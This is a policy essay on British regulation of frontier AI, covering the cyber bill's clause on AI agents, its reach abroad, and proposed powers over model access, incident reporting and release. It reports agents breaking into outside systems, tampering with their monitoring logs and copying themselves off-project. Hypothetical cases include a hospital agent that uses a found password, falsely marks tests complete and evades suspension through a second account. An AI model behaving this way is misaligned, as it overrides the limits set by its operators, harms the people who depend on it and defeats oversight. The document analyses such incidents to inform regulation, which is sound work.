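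Narayan reasonably replied to Dodds that existing law already made a number of the images illegal. The Grok case is not the best argument for a frontier AI bill, because the harm came from a product already in public use, where a regulator can act. But the argument for regulating AI at the point of use doesn't resolve the questions about the institute's powers, because the institute tests models before anyone uses them. Some of the incidents that most worry its directors happened inside companies, with systems that had no customers.

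A better argument for having waited is that a law drafted in 2024 might have missed what agents do inside the companies that build them. The bill that Kyle described was about testing models before release, but by late 2026 the institute was at least as worried about agents' behaviour inside these companies. However, that is a reason to pass an Act that lets ministers update the details rather than to pass no Act.

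### The copyright argument

Narayan gave a new reason for not introducing an AI bill at Labour's conference in autumn 2026. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the minister said Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. The minister therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

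The claim about copyright is partly right. Training a language model means copying a vast amount of text, and in Britain anyone who copies a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. An exception allows copying for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research.

Even so, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it trains on other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law makes training a frontier model in Britain expensive and legally risky, but does not ban it.

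It also does little about models from abroad. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy. Training a model in the United States therefore doesn't break British copyright law, even if the developer then offers the model to British customers.

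The larger problem is that copyright has nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous. A company could license every book in its training data, without any publisher asking about safety, and still build a model that helps people make weapons. In December 2024 ministers had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners objected, although they later backed away from the plan. The change would have removed most of what Narayan was now calling a ban.

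The point about energy and data centres has a similar weakness. The government is trying to attract more data centres, and a system built anywhere can harm people in Britain, even if nobody could build superintelligence there today.

### How AI agents got into the cyber bill

The government introduced the cyber bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). It updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), a set of factsheets, lists the bill's aims as protecting public services, national security and economic stability, and does not include AI among them.

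In committee on 5 February 2026, the Conservative opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed amending the cyber bill to require organisations reporting a cyber incident to say whether it involved a new kind of failure by an autonomous or adaptive AI system, even if someone had prevented the harm. The minister resisted, arguing that the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

This made some sense, because a law that names no particular technology goes out of date more slowly, and a hospital that has lost its patient records needs help whatever the cause. But if nobody has to report that an AI agent was involved, officials can't easily find out how often agents fail or whether the same fault has appeared in several places.

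The government changed its mind after a series of incidents over the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August the institute disclosed what agents had done during its own tests. By early October, Breese could also cite reports that agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, including how organisations might report near misses. Spencer had asked for something similar eight months earlier. The Cabinet Office warned the same day that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

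Ministers tabled their amendment a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Lords agreed to it on 26 October at report stage, normally the last stage at which peers make substantial changes.

Using a bill that was already most of the way through Parliament was much quicker than starting a new one. Ministers had done something similar in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gave them a power to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots that existing law did not cover. But an amendment has to be relevant to the bill it joins. The cyber bill is about the security of computer systems, so ministers could use it to deal with an agent that breaks into a network, but not with a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

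The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can become an Act. The government proposed the AI agent clause and has a Commons majority, so the clause will probably survive, though its wording could still change.

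### What the clause would let ministers do

The clause lets ministers make regulations, so no hospital or developer would have a new duty concerning AI agents on the day the bill became law. Ministers would first have to consult on draft regulations and win a vote in Parliament. MPs and peers can reject regulations but can't normally amend them, so companies and campaigners would have their best chance to influence the details during the consultation.

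The power applies where someone or something has compromised a computer system and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. In the first hours after a break-in, it may be unclear whether an agent acted on its own or a criminal was directing it. Because loss of control only has to be a possible cause, officials can investigate without first proving it, which they would need the investigation to do.

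The mention of oversight as well as control also helps, because staff might lose oversight of an agent while keeping control of it in a narrow sense. For example, they might still be able to switch it off but not know what it has been doing for the past three days.

Other kinds of harm fall outside the trigger. A criminal who directs an agent to attack a bank has not lost control of it, so the ordinary cyber rules apply. An agent that persuades an elderly customer to transfer her savings may have acted outside its instructions without compromising any computer system. A model that fails a safety test before launch has not compromised a system either, so the clause would not give the institute a right to evaluate models before deployment.

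Once an incident meets the test, the regulations could provide for inspection, testing and penalties. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in the online magazine UnHerd, Smith (2026) writes that the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and punish those that refuse. Inspection would matter most at the start, because an agent's supplier often holds the records of what the agent did. Testing could then show whether the agent would do the same thing in another customer's systems.

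The size of the penalties will affect how seriously large companies take these rules. The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for the most serious ordinary breaches at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ministers still have to decide how penalties would work for AI agents and what counts as a near miss. The second question is difficult because an agent's failed attempt to use a password it shouldn't have might count, but a busy company could record thousands of such attempts a week.

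### Whom the bill covers

The cyber bill regulates organisations according to the services they provide, and developing AI is not on its list of services. An AI developer comes under the bill only if it also provides a listed service, or if a regulator decides that it is a critical supplier.

| Organisation | Position under the cyber bill |
|---|---|
| Hospital trust, energy company, water company | Covered as an operator of an essential service if large enough, as under the 2018 regulations |
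| Company that runs other organisations' IT | Newly covered if it is medium-sized or large |
| Data centre in Britain | Newly covered if it is above a size threshold |
| Search engine, online marketplace or cloud service | Covered as a digital service provider, with an exemption for small firms |
| Company that supplies any of the above | Covered only if a regulator designates it as a critical supplier |
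| Developer that uses its models only for its own research | Not covered for that work |

According to Westminster Brief, the minister told the Lords that the cyber bill covers companies running other people's IT because their deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive targets. The same is true of many AI agents, which must be able to open files, send messages and change records to be useful.

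Peers noticed the uncertainty about developers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment that would have required ministers to say whether a "relevant digital service" includes generative AI models and agents. Peers often table amendments like this to get an explanation on the record rather than to change the law. The question was reasonable, because a developer that sells access to its model over the internet is a little like a cloud service, and a chatbot that searches the web is a little like a search engine.

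### How far it reaches abroad

The government's factsheet on its resilience measures for AI agents presents the clause as narrow, but Smith argues that it would let Britain regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". According to Smith, if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer, with the developer counting as a critical supplier.

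The bill reaches beyond Britain. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the newly covered kinds of organisation are in scope if they provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established. Being based in America would not by itself exempt a developer, although enforcing a penalty against it might be difficult.

Under the bill as introduced, however, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier only if the company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the bill already covers and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of causing disruption with a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

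A developer with a contract to provide an agent to a large energy company could meet these conditions. Smith also suggests that the developer of an open-weight model could meet them, but this is less convincing. If an engineer at the energy company downloads the model for free, the developer may not know about it, and it would be odd to say that the developer supplies the company directly.

Designation might also have little effect at first. Written evidence to the Commons committee, published by UK Parliament, criticised the lack of basic duties for the critical suppliers that regulators could designate. Ministers would have to set those duties through regulations.

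The factsheet is therefore right that the clause has a narrow trigger, but companies have good reason to watch how ministers use it. A few large developers abroad could well fall under the bill through their British contracts, and Parliament has put off many of the important choices.

Smith also objects to the lack of scrutiny, and this criticism is stronger. Ministers added the clause after the detailed committee stages in both the Commons and the Lords. MPs could consider it on 24 November, a month after the article appeared, but debates on Lords amendments are usually short and cover many subjects. The later vote on regulations will help, though MPs will have to accept or reject them whole.

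Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point gap may give a rough idea of such a law's effect, although other laws also differ. A power to investigate incidents should have a smaller effect, because it does not make developers wait for permission to launch. That might not hold if regulations required a lot of testing before launch.

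### An agent escapes control in a hospital

Suppose a hospital trust in England uses an AI agent to manage its beds. A British software company provides the agent, which runs on an American developer's model. One night the hospital is full. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old document, uses it to get into the pathology system and marks blood tests as complete so that patients can go home. The night manager suspends the agent's account, but the agent continues through a second account it created. Staff eventually shut down the pathology system and work on paper for two days.

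The trust would have a duty to report the incident because it runs an essential service and its systems have been seriously disrupted. Under the bill, it would send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter explains. Both would go to its regulator, which for hospitals in England is the health department, and to the National Cyber Security Centre. The trust could send the first notification before it knew why the agent had misbehaved.

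The regulator could inspect the trust using its ordinary powers, and would probably learn how the agent got the password. It would have more trouble finding out why the agent ignored the suspension, because the software company has the agent's logs and the American developer knows how it trained the model. The AI agent clause could help here, since the case clearly fits the trigger and the regulations could give officials a right to inspect and test.

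Whether they could use that right against the two companies would depend on the contracts. If the software company is medium-sized or large and manages the trust's IT continuously, the bill covers it. The developer then supplies a regulated company directly and could be designated as a critical supplier. If the software company only sold the trust a product, neither company may be covered, even though the agent, the hospital and the harm to patients are the same.

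Other hospitals would need to know quickly. A regulated IT provider would have to identify the customers likely to have been affected and tell them what had happened, but a firm with 30 employees might be too small to have this duty, even if it served 20 hospitals. MPs discussed a related danger in February, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) includes an amendment that would have limited how many customers in one sector a single IT provider could serve. Such a cap would be a clumsy way to deal with AI agents, because hundreds of small suppliers may all use the same few models.

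Ministers might also be able to order hospitals to stop using the agent. In August they proposed a power to make organisations in critical sectors, including health, restrict or remove a supplier's products (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). But that power is for national security, and an agent that gives too much weight to freeing beds probably wouldn't qualify. The order could also keep the supplier's name secret, so hospitals that had not received it would not be warned.

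Penalties would be the least useful part of the law in this case. A large fine on the trust would take money from the care of the patients whose tests went missing. Fining a supplier that refused to hand over its logs would make more sense.

### The same thing happens on a developer's own servers

Now suppose an American developer is using several hundred agents, running on its own servers in California, to help build its next model. Over five days the agents alter the logs that staff use to monitor them and copy themselves onto machines outside the project. An engineer notices and shuts everything down. No customer is affected.

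This is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July before some of them attacked Hugging Face. It is arguably more worrying than the hospital incident, because the agents were more capable and were working on their own successors. Yet the bill would not require the developer to tell anyone in Britain, because it was not providing a British service from those servers and nobody had compromised the systems of a hospital or any other organisation the bill protects.

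Even if the developer also had a contract with the NHS and a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier, the bill would not obviously cover the incident. The bill deals with the systems a company relies on to supply its customers, and a careful developer keeps its research servers separate from those. The regulator would have a good argument that the incident put the NHS at risk only if the two shared machines or passwords.

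Moving the servers to Britain would make only a limited difference. The bill covers large data centres, which Travers Smith says means the building and its supporting infrastructure, such as electricity, cooling and security. As introduced, it applied to sites with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company used the site only for itself. If the developer rented space, the duties would fall on the owner of the building, who might not know what the tenant's agents were doing while the electricity and cooling kept working normally. A developer with its own large site would be covered, but it could argue that altered research logs did not threaten the data centre's service.

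The position changes if one of the agents gets out and breaks into a British hospital. The hospital must report the attack, which appears to trigger the AI agent clause even though the hospital never bought or used the agent. Officials could examine the hospital's computers, but the evidence they most need is in California. The developer supplies nothing to the hospital, so officials couldn't treat it as a critical supplier on that basis. Unless the regulations provide another way to reach the developer, Britain would have more power over a company that sold the hospital a faulty agent than over one whose agent broke in.

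By then it would have been too late to stop the agents early. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, so a duty to report within 24 hours of becoming aware would not have produced an earlier warning. That would have required someone to be checking OpenAI's internal monitoring beforehand, which the institute can currently do only if the company lets it.

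## Powers to see inside a model and its developer

In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for legislation on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on the 18th and lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent check on companies' safety claims
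4. Too little control over training, containment and companies' own use of unreleased models
5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. Weak rules on liability and redress
10. Weak protection for whistleblowers

Half of these gaps concern information: access to models, independent checks, evidence before release, incident reports and whistleblowers. The others mostly concern what the government could do once it had that information.

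This committee, under an earlier name, complained in September about its long wait for a meeting with the institute. Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing party. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable", but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants targeted laws to deal with known risks, alongside a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

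When Burnham announced his four principles 12 days later, Byrne, the committee's chair, told him they echoed much of its report. None of the principles gave the institute a legal power. Ministers normally have two months to reply to a committee report, so a formal answer is due in January 2027.

### What European and Californian law already require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a working example of these powers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

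The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

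The European Commission's AI Office can check a developer's compliance in stages. It first requests documents, and must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request source code and access to the model through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

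Four months of enforcement is too short to judge how well this works. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening a case against it. The "digital omnibus", a package of changes the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

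The Act has two weaknesses that matter for Britain. It doesn't require the AI Office to test a model before release, so the institute's voluntary testing can happen earlier than a European evaluation. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it's doubtful whether it covers a model that a company keeps for its own use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does more about internal use, but it relies on disclosure instead of inspection and gives officials no right to test a model. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European figure, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risks and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must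 also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### Deciding which developers to cover

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time. Under California's revenue test, a new company with rich investors but few customers could build a very capable model and escape the heavier duties.

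The alternative is to define the dangerous abilities themselves. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft law by the campaign group ControlAI, lists four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. This is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. The definitions are also hard to write. Several require a model to be able to do these things "independently", which might leave out a model that cannot make a weapon alone but is very good at helping a person make one.

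A British Act could combine the two approaches. Developers above a computing power threshold would have to notify the government, and ministers could then add any developer whose model showed dangerous abilities in tests. Ministers would need the power to update the threshold by regulations. The duties should fall on the developer and cover all its frontier models, including those it never sells.

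Parliament would also have to say what officials could demand, and when. The committee's gaps leave room for several designs, of which this is one:

| Power | What officials could obtain | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Versions with and without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; enough computing time | Before release or wide internal use, and after major changes | The developer keeps the only copy of the model |
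| Independent verification | Internal reports, test results, data and staff interviews | Every year, and when officials doubt a claim | Officials may use the material only to judge safety |
| Evidence before release | A written safety argument, including its weak points | Several weeks before release | Officials must respond by a deadline |
| Incident reporting | A short notice, then a full account with records | Within a day if serious; every three months for near misses | Lower penalties for companies that come forward |
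| Whistleblower protection | Information from staff and contractors | At any time | Protection for telling officials does not extend to publishing secrets |

A developer should be able to ask a tribunal to cancel a demand that is too broad or unrelated to safety. But if an appeal put the demand on hold, a company launching a model in ten days could avoid giving access before the launch simply by appealing. The company should therefore have to comply while the tribunal decides, unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

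### Access to models

In May 2026, a minister told MPs in an exchange republished by Westminster Brief that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. Less than four months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving the institute. The committee's case for a statutory power is that a good record of engagement does not guarantee that companies will engage in future.

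If an Act mentioned only "access", the institute might get little more than a customer account. Developers can provide much more. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which can reveal that it has noticed a test or is planning to cheat. Four competing companies managed this within a few months, so a legal duty to do the same for the institute should be workable.

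The Act should also set a minimum testing period, because a right of access that starts the evening before a launch is of little use. Testers who find a serious flaw should be able to test the fix, which the institute could not do properly for GPT-5.5.

The most serious objection is that someone could steal a model's weights (its trained numerical values) and run it without its developer's safeguards for as long as they like. Every outside organisation with access gives thieves another target. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March, which gave access to public models, and had probed its systems in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information.

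This is a good reason to ban officials from taking a copy of the weights, but not to deny them access to the model. If testers use a model on the developer's computers, a thief who steals their key can use the model until somebody cancels the key, but can't keep it. That would still be bad with an unreleased model, so the institute would need strict rules of its own. Under rules that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see a secret model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where both people know which model it is. After the institute's own agents attacked outsiders during tests in 2026, developers could reasonably ask for an independent inspection of the institute's security before they had to give it access.

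### Checking what a company says about itself

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer uses it. Officials need to read documents and talk to staff to learn that, as Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks illustrates.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that the figure might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement left readers more confident than the company was, though it was not false.

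METR knew this because Anthropic had given it inside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

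After the visit, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it judged that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that decides whether it has reached a threshold it set has an obvious reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour, and an outsider with the same documents can at least point out when it does.

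Even this much access left a lot of doubt about the size of the speed-up. METR estimated it at about 2x, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. A legal power to demand the same documents would not have given officials a precise answer either.

The company also controlled what the public could read. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The evaluators could disclose that it had done so, and whether their findings depended on what it removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The terms were worse for a shorter review in October, because Anthropic could veto publication altogether. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes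 (2026) say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. The terms have improved, but that was Anthropic's decision, and it could decide differently next year.

Anthropic said that the redactions to the November report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger argument than the usual appeal to commercial confidentiality, because if AI is speeding up research at one company, publishing how it does so could speed up research everywhere, which would concern people already worried about the pace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Both arguments justify withholding information from the public and competitors, but not from officials whom the law would punish for leaking it.

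Parliament could require developers to give officials everything relevant, and let officials decide what to publish after hearing from the company. It would also have to stop the information from spreading inside government. The institute shares an office with a taskforce that promotes AI, and a developer would be right to worry if its training methods could help a British competitor.

Officials might not need to do all the work themselves. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that an evaluator should have expertise and hold no shares in the company. A British Act could accept reports from outside evaluators that met these sensible conditions, provided the government approved the evaluator and the company couldn't dismiss it for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

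### Evidence before release

The institute has about a hundred technical staff, too few to look for every way each new model might be dangerous. A duty to produce safety evidence would move some of that work to developers, who would have to explain, before releasing a model, why they thought its risk was acceptable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose estimate of research speed METR examined, shows what such evidence could look like. One part covers misalignment, where a model has aims its developer did not intend, and divides the argument into eight claims. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their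 abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

This layout is useful because it lets a critic dispute one claim while accepting the other seven. A British Act could require the same structure, with the test results behind each claim, and a new version whenever the developer substantially changed the model. The report also covers unreleased models, and a British duty should too, because developers use them internally for long periods.

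Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, doubts that anyone knows how to judge this kind of evidence yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to. The institute expressed similar doubts in its letter to Burnham.

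The evidence on loss of control mostly supports Cotra. If she is right, an official safety certificate would do more harm than good, because it would reassure the public without good grounds and the developer could cite it against critics after an accident. The institute's review of a safety argument should therefore not count as approval.

The objection is much weaker against merely requiring the evidence. Tests can show that a model is dangerous even when they can't show that it is safe. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, people can see the problem without a theory of alignment. Written claims can also be checked later. If a company says in March that its monitoring would catch a certain kind of misbehaviour, and in June an agent misbehaves in that way for five days unnoticed, people can take that into account when they assess the company's next safety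 argument. Cotra wants companies to disclose more of their evidence because researchers can't develop proper standards while they must rely on judgements they can't examine.

### Reporting incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cyber tests. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The evidence was already in the company's files, but nobody had looked for it until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

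On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about agents that had worked for hours or days with little human involvement and done things their operators had not anticipated. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported these incidents, but a minister has no way of knowing how many others occurred at companies that didn't report them or never checked.

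The cyber bill would require reports mainly from providers of essential services, so a reporting duty on developers would need a separate law. The most important detail of that law would be how it defines an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control as critical only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell into the deception category.

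A British definition could avoid this by listing events that must be reported whether or not they harm anyone. The list should include an agent entering a system without authorisation, disabling its monitoring or copying itself to an outside machine, as well as the theft of a model's weights. Minor cases would have to go into a periodic summary, because officials who received a separate notice for every record flagged by a company's automated monitoring would soon stop reading them.

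Any such duty falls most heavily on the companies that search most thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic searched its files and had three embarrassing cases to announce, while a developer that deleted its logs every week would have had none. If reports also led to fines, some lawyers would advise their clients against searching thoroughly. Parliament would need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records for a minimum period. It would also need to treat companies that report incidents more leniently than those that hide them. It could punish the failure to keep records even if nobody could prove that an incident had occurred.

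Compulsory reports would also allow a faster response. Anthropic could only encourage other developers to carry out similar searches. An authority that had received OpenAI's report could have told every frontier developer on the same day what to look for and asked for the results within a week.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs could do this because the witnesses had already resigned and were willing to speak in public, but the staff who know most about a current model usually still work for its developer.

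Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already makes it unlawful for an employer to dismiss or mistreat a worker for revealing certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows such wrongdoing and that revealing it is in the public interest. A contract can't take these rights away. Workers are safest going to their employer or to an official body on a government list, because the conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter.

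A frontier developer can do something alarming without breaking any law. Suppose an engineer in London discovers that managers have cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to one. No statute requires any testing. The engineer could argue that the model was likely to endanger people's safety, but that is hard to show for a model nobody has used yet. Parliament could close much of this gap in whistleblower protection without a new whistleblowing law by requiring safety evidence and honest incident reports. Concealing a failed test would then breach a legal obligation, and the existing Act would protect a worker who revealed it.

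Parliament would probably want to protect workers who warn of serious AI risks even where no rule has been broken, and to name the institute or a new regulator as a body they can safely approach. It should also look at whether companies can use shares to deter criticism, since these can be worth more to an AI researcher than several years' salary. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which former staff could have lost shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

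Developers can fairly object that a worker with a grievance might reveal security details or trade secrets and call it a warning. Protecting only disclosures to officials, who would have a duty of secrecy, would address most of that concern. The officials would also need to check whether the warning was true. Today the institute could only ask the company, and asking might reveal who had complained. With a power to demand documents, it could include the relevant test results in a routine request for several months of records.

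## Powers to restrict, stop and penalise

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked ministers what they could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if the institute thought it posed a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that laws for particular sectors give powers to deal with serious risks. The Procurement Act 2023 allows risky suppliers to be excluded from public sector work, and other laws protect the public against chemical and biological incidents.

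None of this would delay the release. The Procurement Act could stop a government department from buying the model, but everyone else could still subscribe to it, and weapons laws mostly apply to people who make weapons or hold the materials. A right of access to models wouldn't give ministers the power to delay a release either. If the institute had been able to test OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5 and found that it didn't work, ministers would have known about the failure, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to launch.

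### How much risk is too much

Someone has to define "too dangerous" before anyone can block a model on those grounds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the lack of a definition first among its ten gaps. Developers currently set their own limits. The MPs argue that the government should decide which risks society accepts, drawing on research and answering to Parliament. That seems right, because a company keeps the profits from a risky launch but bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong.

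Other industries often express such limits as probabilities. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the maximum an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate that risk for a chemical plant because pumps and valves have failure records, but nobody can calculate the chance that a particular model will help start a pandemic.

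A British threshold would therefore have to rely on what testers can observe. It might cover a model that helps people with no training through most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, or one that takes over a well-defended simulated network. The developer of a model that reached the threshold could have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and officials could act if they weren't, so reaching it needn't mean a ban. The tests would need regular updating, since some of the institute's cyber tasks are already too easy for the best models.

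### How the Online Safety Act escalates

Britain already has a law that lets a regulator increase the pressure on a technology company step by step. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can:

1. send an information notice, which makes it an offence to withhold the information without good reason
2. issue a provisional notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaking a duty, and invite a reply
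3. confirm its decision if it is still satisfied that there is a breach, order the company to put it right and impose a fine
4. ask a court to make other businesses, such as payment and advertising firms, stop serving the company
5. ask a court to make internet providers or app stores block the service in Britain

Ofcom doesn't have to go through every step. A court can make an interim order if a breach is likely and the possible harm is too serious to wait for proof. A company can appeal against Ofcom's decisions to the Upper Tribunal, which reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully and reasonably but does not remake the decision.

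Much of this would suit frontier models. The company gets a hearing, the penalties increase, and a judge has to approve a block. But the ordinary procedure can take months, which is too slow if a launch is ten days away. Blocking is also a cruder remedy for a model than for a website, because thousands of British products may send requests to the same model, and a block would break them all, including the harmless ones.

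### Seven powers and their limits

The table adapts this approach to frontier models. It is one possible design, and no British law yet provides it.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides, and how fast | Standard of proof | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a fix | A specific serious flaw | Safety officials, within days | Reasonable grounds to believe the flaw exists | Tribunal; an appeal suspends the order |
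| Set conditions | A danger that safeguards can contain | Safety officials, before release | More likely than not that the model is dangerous without them | Tribunal; conditions apply meanwhile |
| Delay a release | An unfinished test or unrepaired flaw | Safety officials for 14 days; a minister for longer | Reasonable belief at first; more likely than not for an extension | Tribunal hearing within a week |
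| Restrict use in Britain | Serious harm that milder steps have not stopped | A court, within weeks, or days if urgent | More likely than not; a strong initial case if urgent | Court hearing |
| Order a shutdown | Imminent danger to life or essential services | A minister, within hours | Reasonable belief that nothing milder would work | Automatic review by a judge within two days |
| Fine the developer | Breach of a duty or an order | A regulator, after months | More likely than not | Tribunal, before payment |
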